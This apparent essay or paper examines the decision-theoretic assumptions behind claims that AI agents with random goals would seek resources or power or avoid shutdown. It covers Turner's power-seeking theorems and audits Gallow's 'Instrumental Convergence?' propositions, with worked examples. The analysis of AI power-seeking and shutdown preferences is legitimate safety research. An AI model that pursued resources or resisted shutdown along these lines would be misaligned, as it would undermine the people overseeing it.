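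The philosopher Lara Buchak defends these preferences. In her risk-weighted theory, an agent has a risk function r as well as credences and utilities. For a gamble with two outcomes, where p is the probability of the better one, the value is

u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)].

If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious, since a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of the improvement. With more outcomes, the agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each successive increase in utility, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that much utility.

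Suppose $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and r(p) = p². The certain million is worth 1 and the alternative lottery is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901, so the agent takes the million. A 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02 and an 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, so the agent prefers the chance of $5 million. The agent therefore has both common preferences.

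The same risk function changes what the pi machine does. With utilities of 1, 2 and 5, an expected utility maximiser tries to get the second computer if its credence in success, p, is above 0.25. The risk-weighted machine tries only if 1 + 4p² is greater than 2, so p must be above 0.5. At a credence of 0.4, only the expected utility maximiser tries, although both machines have the same goal and beliefs. Claims that agents would take risks to gain resources therefore depend on what we assume rationality requires.

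Gustafsson argues that violating independence can also cost an agent money. Some risk-weighted agents prefer $1 million for certain to a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, but prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Suppose such an agent owns a ticket with an 11% chance of reaching a second stage, which offers a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. The agent's overall chance of winning the $5 million is then 10%.

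The agent knows that if it reaches the second stage, someone will offer it $1 million in place of the remaining gamble, and that it will accept. If it leaves that swap possible, it therefore has an 11% chance of $1 million. It prefers the original 10% chance of $5 million, so it pays a small fee now to make the swap impossible. But it could have kept the original gamble for free by turning down the offer when it came. The argument depends on the agent treating its future choice as something to predict, because an agent that could decide now to refuse the offer later would not need to pay the fee.

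### What the agent must believe

A rational agent's credences must also satisfy the laws of probability, so its credences in rain and in no rain must add up to 1. Suppose both are 0.6, and for each outcome the agent will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if that outcome happens. It buys both tickets for $1.20 and collects $1 whatever the weather, losing 20 cents. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Thornley notes that Dutch books constrain only beliefs, so an agent whose credences satisfy the laws of probability could still have incomplete or cyclic preferences.

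The agent must also update on evidence. The standard rule is to replace its credence in a hypothesis with its earlier credence in that hypothesis *given* the evidence. Suppose the pi machine has a credence of 0.5 that an attempt on the second computer would succeed. It thinks a warning light would be on in 20% of the cases where an attempt would succeed and 80% of the cases where it would fail. It then sees that the light is on. Its new credence in success is

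(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2.

That is below the 0.25 needed to make the attempt worthwhile, so the machine keeps calculating. Its goal has not changed.

### Separating beliefs from goals

Someone who saw only the machine's choice could not tell which credence and utilities led to it. Its utilities might be 1, 2 and 5 and its credence in success 0.2, which makes an attempt worth 1.8. Or it might have a credence of 0.5 but not care much for extra digits, so that its utilities are 1, 2 and 2.5 and an attempt is worth 1.75. In both cases it prefers to carry on, which is worth 2.

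The difficulty is general, because credences and utilities affect expected utility only when multiplied together. Suppose an agent, whose utility we measure in dollars, will pay up to $2 for a ticket that wins a book if it rains. Its credence in rain times the book's value is therefore $2, but the credence could be 0.5 and the value $4, or 0.25 and $8.

Savage's method is to collect more choices. Suppose the agent would also pay up to $6 for a ticket that wins the book if it stays dry. If the book is worth the same in all weathers, the agent's credence in rain must be 0.25 and the book must be worth $8, since 0.25 × 8 = 2 and 0.75 × 8 = 6. But if the agent likes to read in the park, the book may be worth $4 on a wet day and $12 on a dry one. Then a credence of 0.5 also fits both choices. More bets with the book as the prize do not settle which description is right. We need an assumption about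 what the agent values, or evidence about its beliefs from some other source. Researchers who infer a language model's preferences from its choices face the same problem.

Bales makes the same point about prediction. Limiting the possible utility functions doesn't make the model informative if we still allow any credences. He suggests assuming that capable systems' beliefs roughly follow the evidence. This is more plausible than most assumptions about their goals, since poor beliefs would make a system worse at almost any task.

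### Tiny credences and enormous prizes

A very small credence can decide what an agent does. Suppose the pi machine's utility is still the number of digits in millions, with no upper limit. Someone describes a scheme that would take the whole day and yield 10 quadrillion digits, a utility of 10 billion, if it worked and nothing if it didn't. The machine's credence that the scheme would work is one in a billion, so the scheme's expected utility is 10, and the machine chooses it over the safe option, which has a utility of 2. If the machine's credence were a thousand times lower, a promise of a thousand times as many digits would bring the expected utility back to 10.

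Continuity does not prevent this, because it guarantees only that for any given prize there is a chance too small to be worth taking, and if utility is unbounded, there is always a bigger prize. Putting an upper limit on utility would prevent it. If no number of digits could be worth more than 1,000 to the machine, a one-in-a-billion chance could be worth at most a millionth, and the machine would carry on calculating.

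Bales discusses a more extreme case, in which an agent values some outcome infinitely and a stranger offers to provide it for £100. He points out that the stranger may be lying, and that the agent should ask whether there is a better way to spend £100 on getting that outcome. This would help the agent avoid swindlers, but the agent may still end up spending its money on the best long shot it can find. A prediction about its behaviour can therefore depend on credences too small for anyone to measure.

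### Predictors and later choices

The expected utility formula uses the agent's credence in each outcome *given* an act, and philosophers disagree about how to understand this. *Evidential* decision theory takes it to be the credence the agent would have in the outcome on learning that it had done the act. *Causal* decision theory takes it to be the agent's credence that the outcome would result if it did the act. The two theories usually agree. When the pi machine considers an attempt on the second computer, the attempt matters because of the effects it would have.

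Different accounts of rationality can require different choices when someone has predicted what the agent will do. Gallow imagines an agent that wants only paperclips and values each one equally. It must decide whether to give us one paperclip. Yesterday we examined its program and gave it 100 paperclips if we predicted that it would give us one today. Our predictions are never wrong, and the agent knows this.

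| | We predicted it would pay | We predicted it would not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 1 paperclip | 99 | −1 |
| Pay nothing | 100 | 0 |

If the agent does not know what we predicted, evidential decision theory recommends paying, because the agent would conclude that it had 99 paperclips if it learned that it had paid, and none if it learned that it hadn't. Causal decision theory recommends keeping the paperclip, because the prediction is already made and the agent ends up with one more by not paying, whatever we predicted. If the agent *does* know the prediction, even the evidential agent keeps the paperclip, because paying would no longer be evidence that it has more paperclips.

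Gallow then adds an earlier stage and calls the result Pay for Ignorance. At stage 1, the agent can give us 90 paperclips. If it does, we keep the prediction secret. If it doesn't, we reveal the prediction before stage 2, when the agent decides whether to give us one paperclip. Assuming our prediction is right, an evidential agent can expect these totals from each plan:

| Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Expected total |
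|---|---|---|
| Pay 90 | Pay 1 | 9 |
| Pay 90 | Pay nothing | −90 |
| Pay nothing | Pay 1 | 99 |
| Pay nothing | Pay nothing | 0 |

The best plan is to pay nothing at stage 1 and one paperclip at stage 2, which would leave the agent with 99. A *sophisticated* agent predicts its own later choices and plans around them. It knows that if it hears the prediction, it will refuse to pay at stage 2, so we will have predicted this and given it nothing in advance. It therefore can't carry out the best plan, and paying nothing at stage 1 would leave it with 0. It pays 90 to stay ignorant because it will then pay the one paperclip at stage 2 and finish with 9.

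A *resolute* agent picks the best plan at the start and keeps to it, even when another choice has higher expected utility when the time comes to act. It pays nothing at stage 1, hears that we predicted it would pay, and pays the one paperclip anyway, finishing with 99. Gallow adds that an agent able to bind itself in advance, as Ulysses did by having himself tied to the mast, would behave the same way.

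These figures depend on the evidential reading. A causal agent would refuse to pay at stage 2 whether or not it knew the prediction, so it would gain nothing from not knowing. It would pay at neither stage and get 0, whether sophisticated or resolute.

The resolute agent's larger total does not settle which policy is rational. Gustafsson examines six accounts of resolute choice and rejects them all as answers to money pumps. If the agent keeps to its plan when it now prefers not to, it acts against everything it currently cares about. If it changes its preferences to match the plan, it escapes exploitation only by giving up the preferences that exposed it. And if making a plan removes its ability to deviate, it had an extra option at the start that the decision tree should have included.

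To predict a system's behavior, we need to ask which kind of agent it resembles, because the answer can change the predicted probabilities. In Gallow's Russian roulette game, for instance, a sophisticated agent is more likely to take the safe option than a resolute one.

### Which assumptions each claim needs

A claim about a single choice between outcomes known in advance needs very few of these rationality requirements, while a claim about risky plans that unfold over time needs most of them.

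| Kind of claim | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| The agent would choose X over Y when both results are certain | Complete and transitive preferences over the results |
| A slight improvement to X would make an undecided agent choose it | No preferential gap between X and the alternative |
| The agent would take a risk to get X | All four axioms and a credence in success, or a stated alternative such as risk weighting |
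| The agent would give up a safe result for a minute chance of X | A credence in success, and a utility for X large enough to make up for it |
| The agent would change its choice after learning something | Credences that obey probability and update on evidence |
| The agent would do X although someone has predicted its choice | An evidential or causal reading of expected utility |
| The agent would do X now because of the choices it leads to | Sophisticated or resolute choice |
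| The agent chose X, so it has a certain goal | Separate evidence about its credences, and limits on its possible utility functions |
| Most agents would choose X | Whatever is needed to predict each agent's choice, and a goal distribution |
| Capable systems will come to maximise expected utility | Pressure against exploitable behaviour that outweighs the cost of removing it, and limits on utility functions that give the claim content |

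## Choosing the range of goals and how to weigh them

Assuming that an agent maximises expected utility rules out no behaviour until we limit the utility functions it might have. A modeller first has to decide what the agent assigns utilities to, which determines the goals it could have, and then decide how probable each goal is.

### What utilities attach to

The pi machine's utilities were assigned to *final outcomes*, meaning the number of digits it had at the end of the day. Tarsney likewise assigns utilities to the endpoints of a decision tree. How the agent reached an endpoint matters only if the modeller includes it in the endpoint's description.

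Utilities can also attach to *momentary states*, snapshots of the world at one time. In a Markov decision process, an agent moves between states by its actions and collects a reward in each state. If it passes through states s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, it tries to maximise

R(s₁) + γR(s₂) + γ²R(s₃) + …,

where R(s) is the reward in state s and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The AI researcher Alexander Turner and his colleagues used this model to prove theorems about power-seeking.

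Some ordinary goals are hard to express as preferences over single states of the world. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, imagines someone who wants to write a book so timeless that at least one person reads it every year for a thousand years. No snapshot of the world shows whether the writer has succeeded, because records of earlier readers may be missing or false. Adding up a reward for each year with a reader doesn't capture the goal either, because 999 such years would score almost as well as 1,000, but the writer would consider 999 a failure. Ngo thinks that people who live by moral rules are also easier to describe as caring about how events unfold than about any single state.

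A third option is to attach utilities to *features* of states. In Pac-Man, for example, the player scores points for eating dots, whatever else is on the screen. If a goal is a weighted sum of two features, two numbers are enough to describe it, even if there are a thousand states.

The most general option is to define goals over *whole histories*, which are complete sequences of states and actions. We can rewrite any of the goals above this way, so this may look like the safest choice.

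### A goal for any behaviour

But this generality lets some utility function fit any behaviour, as in Bales's objection. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made the same argument about an agent's whole policy, meaning what it would do after every possible history. His utility function gives the agent 1 each time it does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, notes that others had made this observation before him and gives the example of a creature that just twitches.

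The construction needs a small change if the agent can end its own run. Suppose the policy is to switch off at step 3 of a possible 100. An agent that follows the policy gets a utility of 3, but one that deviates once by staying on could get up to 99. The modeller can fix this by assigning a utility of 1 to the exact history the policy produces and 0 to every other history.

Ngo largely agrees with Shah, and his example of a traveller shows that the same choices can look irrational or reasonable depending on what utilities attach to. The traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If their utilities attach to states, such as being in a certain city with a certain amount of money, they seem to have cyclic preferences and have lost $150. But they may just like round trips, if their utilities attach to histories.

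A model that allows both explanations can't predict what the traveller will do. One history-based utility function favours going to San Jose, another favours staying at home, and so on for every possible journey. We can't tell which function fits until we have seen the journey.

Attaching utilities to states doesn't fully solve the problem. Ngo points out that an agent indifferent between all states can do anything without acting against its preferences. He also knows of no coherence theorem that requires utilities to attach to states, so a modeller who makes this choice needs a separate argument for it. Ngo later noted that he stood by the broad argument but was no longer confident that his two definitions, one based on states and one on histories, were useful.

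We can use the model to make predictions once we consider some goals more probable than others. Suppose we think there is a 95% chance that the traveller cares only about where they end up and how much money they have left, and a 5% chance that they like round trips. We can then predict that they probably won't pay to go in a circle. For an AI system, someone might defend such weights by pointing out that developers who score a system on its results will penalise it for going in circles. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on a fact about training.

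### Small worlds and grand worlds

Even in a single choice, the modeller has to decide whether an outcome includes the act that led to it. Gallow calls the decision grand-world if it does, and small-world if two acts can lead to the same outcome. He illustrates the difference with a case called Certain and Uncertain Acts. The agent has one act for each possible world (each way things might turn out) that is certain to bring that world about, and a single uncertain act that could bring about any of them.

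The uncertain act is like the ticket for prizes a, b and c. If the worlds are small, no goal makes the uncertain act better than every certain act, and an agent would be willing to choose it only if the agent liked all the worlds equally.

If the worlds are grand, getting a world through the uncertain act is a different outcome from getting it through a certain act. To prove that some goals then favour the uncertain act, Gallow assigns utility x to every outcome in which the agent takes that act and a smaller utility y to every other outcome. The uncertain act then has an expected utility of x, and every other act has y. Since this works for any act and any such pair of numbers, every act in a grand-world decision is uniquely best for infinitely many goals. Shah's construction does the same for a whole policy.

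Gallow prefers grand worlds because the thesis he is testing is meant to predict what would happen in the real world, where a machine might care about how it spends its time as well as the results. He notes that many formal studies of instrumental convergence, including one by Turner and his colleagues, start from small worlds.

The choice can matter a great deal. The agent in the earlier example can take prize a, b or c, or a ticket that gives one of the three with equal chances. If the utilities of all outcomes are independent draws from the same bell curve, the agent never takes the ticket in the small-world version, which has three outcomes. In the grand-world version, choosing prize a and winning it with the ticket are different outcomes, so there are six outcomes in total, and the agent takes the ticket about 19% of the time.

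An example from Turner shows the same effect on a claim about survival. An agent first either goes up and lives or goes down and dies. It then takes one of two actions, which lead to different observations only if it is alive. If we record actions, there are four histories, two for each first move, so a goal distribution that treats all four alike makes the agent equally likely to go up or down. If we record only observations, there are three histories, and the agent lives in two of them, so it goes up with probability 2/3.

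Gallow gives a good reason to *allow* goals that depend on the act itself, but that reason doesn't settle how common such goals are or how much they matter to the agents that have them. Both depend on the goal distribution.

### Five ways to weigh goals

Gallow assumes a finite number of worlds and puts four conditions on our probabilities for the agent's utilities. First, the probabilities are spread smoothly enough that no exact utility has a positive probability. Second, every world has the same expected utility, which he calls μ. Third, a world's utility is as likely to exceed μ by any given amount as to fall short of it by that amount. Fourth, the utilities are independent, so learning how much the agent wants some worlds doesn't change our probabilities for how much it wants the others. For some results he also assumes that every world's utility follows the same bell curve.

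Tarsney uses different conditions. With a finite number of outcomes, we can scale every utility to lie between 0 and 1. A goal is then a point in a cube with one dimension per outcome. Tarsney calls a distribution over these points *symmetric* if swapping utilities between outcomes never changes the probability, and *regular* if every region of the cube with nonzero volume has nonzero probability. He also assigns zero probability to goals that value all outcomes equally.

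Neither set of conditions implies the other. Suppose three outcomes have independent utilities from bell curves with the same mean, but the curve for outcome b is ten times as wide as the other two. This meets Gallow's basic conditions, but it isn't symmetric in Tarsney's sense. Outcome b is usually the best or the worst, and it is best about 48% of the time. Now suppose the agent usually has one favourite outcome, chosen at random, with a utility near 1, and values the rest near 0. If we also give every other kind of goal a small probability, this meets Tarsney's conditions. But the utilities aren't independent, because if we learn that the agent loves one outcome, we can infer that it probably cares little for the rest.

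Turner starts with a reward or utility function and no probabilities. He considers every *permutation* of the function, meaning every way of reassigning its numbers to the outcomes, and counts how many favour an act. With three outcomes and the numbers 0, 1 and 5, there are six permutations, and a given outcome gets the 5 in two of them. A proportion that holds for every starting function also holds as a probability under any symmetric distribution, because such a distribution makes all permutations of a function equally likely.

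Turner himself came to think that counting every permutation was unrealistic. Most permutations of Pac-Man's score would reward one screen and punish another for no reason anyone could state. Permuting also leaves the numbers unchanged. In his example based on the strategy game StarCraft II, the reward is a weighted sum of the resources an agent has at the end. He expects the trained agent to gather as much as it can of any resource with a positive weight, and to throw its resources away if all the weights are negative. Swapping negative weights around never makes one of them positive, so we can't predict which kind of agent to expect by counting permutations. We need to know which weights a developer would choose.

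A modeller could instead give more weight to *simple* goals. A common method is to write each goal in a formal language and give it a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the length in bits of its shortest description. A 20-bit goal then gets 2⁹⁸⁰ times the weight of a goal that needs 1,000 bits to list every step of a particular history. This makes most of the goals in Shah's construction very improbable, but not those with short descriptions, such as "always twitch". The weights also depend on the language. If making paperclips takes 30 bits to describe in one language and 20 in another that has a word for them, the goal gets 1,024 times more weight in the second.

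Finally, a modeller could weigh goals by how often a training procedure would produce them. This is the most relevant distribution for predicting what a trained system will do, but the modeller needs evidence about what systems learn, and knowing the training reward is not enough. Turner now thinks it is a misconception that reward functions specify a system's goals, since reward only shapes what the system learns. For example, a system might score well by learning rules of conduct without wanting the results that the developers rewarded.

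| Weighting | What the modeller assumes | What the modeller claims not to know |
|---|---|---|
| Independent utilities | Equal means, symmetry around the mean, independence | How much the agent wants any outcome, even after learning how much it wants the others |
| Permutation symmetry | Swapping utilities changes no probability; no region is ruled out; complete indifference has probability zero | Which outcome has which utility |
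| Counting permutations | Each reassignment of a given list of numbers counts equally | Which outcome gets which number on the list |
| Simplicity | Goals with shorter descriptions are more probable | Everything about the goal except how long its description would be |
| Training | Goals are as probable as training makes them | Which of the goals that training could produce this system has |

### Counting depends on description

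Suppose a machine can spend the night writing poems, proving theorems or switched off. If our distribution over goals treats these three outcomes alike and rules out ties, being off is best for 1/3 of goals.

But the machine can be off in four ways, since its memory may be intact or blank and its case open or closed. If the machine can choose among them and we treat each as a separate outcome, there are six outcomes in all, and some form of being off is best for two-thirds of goals. If chance decides which one it gets, being off becomes a lottery, and the machine is less likely to prefer it.

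| Description of being off | Probability that the machine prefers it |
|---|---|
| One outcome | 33% |
| Four outcomes, and the machine picks one | 67% |
| Four outcomes, and chance picks one | 28% |

The last figure assumes that the four combinations are equally likely and that all six utilities are independent draws from the same bell curve. If we also divide poems and theorems into four kinds each and let the machine pick, being off is best for 4 goals in 12, or 1/3 again. The answer therefore depends on how finely we describe one option relative to the others.

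This is a version of an old problem with the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities should have equal probabilities if we have no reason to favour any of them. Suppose all we know about a factory is that it makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. The probability that the next cube has a side of 1 centimetre or less is 1/2 if we spread our probability evenly over lengths, but 1/8 if we spread it evenly over volumes, which go up to 8 cubic centimetres. We have no reason to favour any length or any volume, so the principle gives us no way to choose between the two answers.

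Permutation symmetry applies the same principle to outcomes. It treats no outcome as special, but the modeller must first decide what counts as one outcome. Part of this decision depends on facts about the machine's situation that we can check, such as whether it really can choose to have its case open. But treating an open case and a closed case as separate outcomes with unrelated utilities also assumes that the machine might care about its case as much as it cares about poems. That is an assumption about the machine's goals, which we were supposed to know nothing about.

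Defining goals over features instead of states can also change the count. In another of Turner's examples, an agent can go left, where it has two places to stop, or right, where it has three. If each place has its own utility and we treat all five alike, the best place is on the right for 3/5 of goals. But the only shape on the left is a triangle, while the right has a circle and a star. If the agent cares only about shapes and we treat the three alike, its favourite shape is on the right for 2/3 of goals.

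### Are similar outcomes valued alike?

Gallow posted an early version of his paper online, and several readers objected to the independence condition. One wrote that "we should expect 'similar' worlds to be valued similarly". If an agent loves a world with a million paperclips, it probably also likes one with a million and one, but under independence we can't infer anything about the second from the first.

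Treating every ranking of outcomes as equally probable has the same drawback. Ten outcomes, with 0 to 9 paperclips, can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, and only one always places more paperclips higher. An agent therefore has less than a one-in-three-million chance of being a simple paperclip maximiser. A wider group includes every agent that has a favourite number and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. These agents account for 512 rankings, or about 1 in 7,000. Nearly all the probability goes to agents whose preferences jump up and down as the number of paperclips increases.

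Machines may not share human ideas of similarity, but that doesn't justify assuming independence. A machine might care whether the number of paperclips is prime, in which case 7 and 8 would be very different while 7 and 8,191 would be alike. This machine still values outcomes alike when they share the feature it cares about. Any physical machine must also store its goals. Three hundred successive choices between two actions produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible histories, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no machine could store a separate utility for each.

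We can use the ticket example to test how much independence matters. We calculated the figure of 19% by assuming that the utility of choosing prize a is unrelated to the utility of winning it with the ticket. For most agents that want prizes, the two should be closely related. Let ρ be the correlation between the utilities of getting the same prize in these two ways, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are always equal. We can leave everything else unchanged.

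| Correlation ρ | Probability that the agent takes the ticket |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% |
| 0.9 | 4% |
| 1 | 0 |

The first row is Gallow's grand-world model, and the last row gives the same answer as the small-world model. So a modeller can accept his reason for using grand worlds and still reject the 19%. Gallow also proves that, under his conditions, an agent choosing among four acts in a grand-world decision takes each act with a probability of at least 12.5%. With a correlation above 0.5, the ticket's probability falls below that minimum, so the theorem depends on independence.

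His result that a random agent is equally likely to prefer either of two acts is more robust. It holds even when utilities are correlated, as long as every utility function is as probable as its mirror image, in which each utility μ + x becomes μ − x. The mirror image reverses every preference, so each utility function that ranks one act higher is matched by an equally probable one that ranks the other higher.

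In the online draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow answered a critic of his assumptions by asking which distribution he should use instead. He had chosen the most natural one he could think of, as a charitable reading of the claim that most goals favour seeking power. It is reasonable to ask anyone who talks about "most" goals to specify a distribution over them.

Some of the readers named alternatives. One was a *Gaussian process*, a method of drawing random functions whose values follow bell curves and are correlated according to a rule the modeller supplies. With a suitable rule, similar worlds get similar utilities. One reader proposed drawing goals this way for an agent that spends a million time steps changing a world described by a thousand numbers. This reader expected most such agents to improve their technology early, because better technology would give them more control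 later. Gallow replied that he was not at all confident about what would happen. A Gaussian process is more realistic than drawing each world's utility independently, but the modeller still has to say which worlds are similar, so the problem of description remains.

Another reader argued that the only distribution that isn't arbitrary is the one that training procedures produce. For predicting what a particular kind of AI system will do, this is the best answer to Gallow's question, but nobody can calculate with that distribution without evidence about what training produces. A tester who lacks that evidence can still vary the assumptions, as in the table above. For example, an agent would take the ticket more than one time in eight only if the correlation were below 0.5, so anyone who claims it would do so has to defend a correlation that low.

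## A complete worked test with randomly drawn goals

Gallow asks whether a superintelligent agent with randomly drawn goals would choose some kinds of act more than 1/n of the time when n acts are available. He counts any such acts as convergent means, in a weak sense. He uses grand-world decisions and the independent, symmetric utilities described earlier. He states his main results as five propositions, which a choice among three buttons can illustrate.

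The red button has one possible result. The blue button has two equally likely results, and the green button has four. All seven results are different. The agent knows these probabilities, but we don't know which results it wants.

### Two buttons

*Proposition 1* implies that, for any two buttons, infinitely many goals favour the first over the second and infinitely many favour the second over the first. *Proposition 2* applies because the decision is grand-world, and it implies that each button is the single best act for infinitely many goals. Both proofs work by picking utilities that suit the act, so we can't infer from either result which button the agent will probably press.

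*Proposition 3* does concern probability. It is the result that random goals are just as likely to favour one act over another as the reverse, and the mirror-image argument for it is easy to check on red and blue. Let r be the utility of red's result, and b₁ and b₂ the utilities of blue's two results. Red beats blue by

r − (b₁ + b₂)/2.

Suppose the mean utility is 0 and an agent's utilities are r = 3, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 2. This agent prefers red by 1.5. An agent with utilities of −3, −1 and −2 prefers blue by 1.5, and under Gallow's conditions the two sets of utilities are equally probable. An agent with randomly drawn utilities therefore prefers red half the time and blue half the time.

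Gallow proves this with characteristic functions, which encode probability distributions and take only real values when a distribution is symmetric around zero. The characteristic function of red's margin over blue is a product of real-valued functions, so it is also real-valued, and the margin must be symmetric around zero. Pairing each goal with its mirror image proves the same result more simply.

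Proposition 3 also limits the results the test can give in a one-off choice. To be best, an act must beat every other act, and it beats any given one with probability 1/2. So no act can be best with a probability above 1/2, however many acts there are. Gallow sometimes describes his results as giving certain choices "better than even odds", which his own theorem rules out for one-off choices. When readers of his online draft asked about this, he explained that by a bias he means a probability greater than 1/n.

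### Three buttons

For *Proposition 4*, Gallow also assumes that every outcome's utility follows the same bell curve. The proposition is that an act becomes more likely to be best as it leaves less to chance. Red's expected utility is a single draw from the bell curve, so it may be far above or below the mean. Green's is the average of four draws, and it is usually closer to the mean because high draws tend to cancel low ones. Red is therefore more likely than Green to beat both of its rivals.

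Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by its *magnitude*. If the act's possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its magnitude is

√(p₁² + p₂² + …).

Red's magnitude is 1, blue's is √(1/4 + 1/4) ≈ 0.71, and green's is √(4 × 1/16) = 0.5. If we don't know the agent's goals, our uncertainty about an act's expected utility, measured as a standard deviation, is the act's magnitude times the standard deviation of a single outcome's utility.

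We can now calculate how often each button is best. Red is best if its margin over blue and its margin over green are both positive. Let ρ be the correlation between an act's margins over its two rivals. The margins are correlated because both include the act's own expected utility. If the act has magnitude m and its rivals have magnitudes m₁ and m₂, then

ρ = m² / √((m² + m₁²)(m² + m₂²)).

The probability that both margins are positive is

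1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π,

with the angle in radians. A simple case confirms that the formula is plausible. If all three acts have the same magnitude, ρ is 1/2 and arcsin(ρ) is π/6, so each act is best with probability 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3, as it should be. For red, ρ is 1/√(1.5 × 1.25) = 0.73, and the probability comes to 38%.

| Button | Possible results | Magnitude | ρ | Best | In the middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
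| Red | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| Blue | 2 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 33% | 34% | 33% |
| Green | 4 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 29% | 42% | 29% |

Gallow gives the same three percentages in his illustration. Red is also the most likely to be worst, because every goal that ranks red first has a mirror image that ranks it last. The bias is fairly small, since going from complete certainty to an even four-way gamble lowers a button's chance of being best by only 9 percentage points.

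By Proposition 5, an agent facing a grand-world decision with n acts chooses each act with a probability of at least 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three acts. The proof compares green with one rival at a time. Green has higher expected utility than red with probability 1/2. If it does, that is evidence that green's expected utility is high, so the probability that it also exceeds blue's is at least 1/2. With n − 1 rivals, the probability that green exceeds them all is a product of n − 1 factors, each at least 1/2.

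An act comes close to this limit if it spreads its probability over a huge number of outcomes. Its expected utility is then almost exactly the mean, so it is best only if every other act falls below the mean. With ten acts the limit is 1 in 512, or about 0.2%, so the guarantee is very weak when there are many acts.

### Checking a proof

Proposition 4 is a good example of how to audit a proof, because one step of Gallow's argument is wrong although the result is essentially right. He writes the probability that an act is best as an integral. For three acts, it is

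∫ φ(x) × Φ(x × m/m₁) × Φ(x × m/m₂) dx.

Here x is the act's expected utility, measured in standard deviations above the mean. φ(x) is the density of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from that curve is below z. Each Φ in the integral is therefore the probability that a particular rival does worse. Gallow argues that when m increases, each Φ increases, so the integral does too.

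This is true only when x is positive. If x is negative, increasing m makes x × m/m₁ more negative, so Φ decreases. An act that is below average falls further below it and becomes less likely to beat the other acts.

We can catch such a mistake by trying the argument on a case where we already know the answer. With only two acts, Proposition 3 shows that each is best half the time. But the integral then contains a single Φ, and the argument would imply that the act that leaves less to chance is more likely to be best. Proposition 4 can therefore hold only for three or more acts, although Gallow states it for any grand-world decision. Before reporting a gap like this in a manuscript, an auditor should check whether the author fixed it in print. Here, the published article contains the same step.

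We can repair the proof by considering x and −x together, since the bell curve makes them equally probable. Suppose the act's rivals have equal magnitudes and x is 1 or −1.

| | Act has the same magnitude as its rivals | Act has twice their magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of beating one rival when x = 1 | 0.841 | 0.977 |
| Chance of beating one rival when x = −1 | 0.159 | 0.023 |
| Sum of these chances | 1 | 1 |
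| Chance of beating two rivals when x = 1 | 0.708 | 0.955 |
| Chance of beating two rivals when x = −1 | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| Sum of these chances | 0.733 | 0.956 |

The gain at 1 cancels the loss at −1 when there is one rival, but is much larger than the loss when there are two. For any positive x, when one Φ rises at x, it falls by the same amount at −x. But the rise is multiplied by the chances of beating the other rivals at x, which are above 1/2, and the fall by the chances at −x, which are below 1/2. So each pair contributes more as m increases, and the proposition is true for three or more acts.

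### Goals that most outcomes fail to satisfy

A correct theorem can still depend heavily on its assumptions, and changing one is the easiest way to check. Suppose each outcome is worth 1 to the agent with probability 0.1 and is otherwise worth 0. Tarsney calls an agent "hard to please" if it finds most outcomes nearly as bad as possible, as it would if it wanted one particular thing that few outcomes contain.

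Let this agent choose between a certain act, with one possible outcome, and a spread act, with ten equally likely ones. The spread act is better if the certain outcome is worthless and at least one of the ten is not. The probability of this is

0.9 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) = 0.59.

The certain act is better if its outcome is worth 1 and at least one of the ten is worthless, which has a probability of almost exactly 0.1. Otherwise the acts tie. The agent therefore prefers the spread act 59% of the time and the certain act 10% of the time, whereas under Gallow's conditions it would be equally likely to prefer either. The agent prefers the spread act more often because the certain act usually offers nothing it wants, while the spread act usually offers a small chance of something it wants, and not because it enjoys taking chances.

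Adding a second certain act, with its own separate outcome, gives us a direct comparison with Proposition 4.

| Goal distribution | Spread act is best | One of the two certain acts is best | All three tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 26% | 74% | 0 |
| Each outcome worth 1 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 53% | 19% | 28% |

The new distribution violates two of Gallow's conditions, since it is neither smooth nor symmetric around its mean. To see which violation matters, we can add a tiny random amount to every utility, as likely to be positive as negative. This makes the distribution smooth and breaks ties evenly. In the choice between two acts, the agent now prefers the spread act about 74% of the time, so the reversal comes from the lack of symmetry.

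The result also depends on the direction of the asymmetry. If each outcome is worth 1 with probability 0.9, the agent is what Tarsney calls "easy to please", and the figures for the two acts swap, so it prefers the certain act 59% of the time and the spread act 10% of the time. This is because the spread act usually carries some risk of one of the few outcomes the agent dislikes. The claim that random goals favour leaving less to chance therefore needs an assumption about how many outcomes the agent would be happy with.

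### Take or Wait

So far the agent has made only one choice. Gallow's example of a longer sequence of choices is Take or Wait, in which an agent sees a new prize each day. It can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next.

Suppose there are ten prizes, a to j, and an agent that reaches the last day gets j. If the utilities of the prizes are independent draws from the same bell curve, each prize is the agent's favourite with probability 1/10. The agent takes prize a on the first day only if a is its favourite, so it waits with probability 9/10.

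A resolute agent and a sophisticated agent reach this result in different ways. The resolute agent chooses among ten complete plans. Each plan leads to one prize for certain, so all ten are equally likely to be best, and nine of them begin with waiting. The sophisticated agent compares a with the prize it predicts it will take later, which is its favourite among the other nine. Although it prefers a to any particular one of those with probability 1/2, it takes a now only if it prefers a to all nine, which has probability 1/10.

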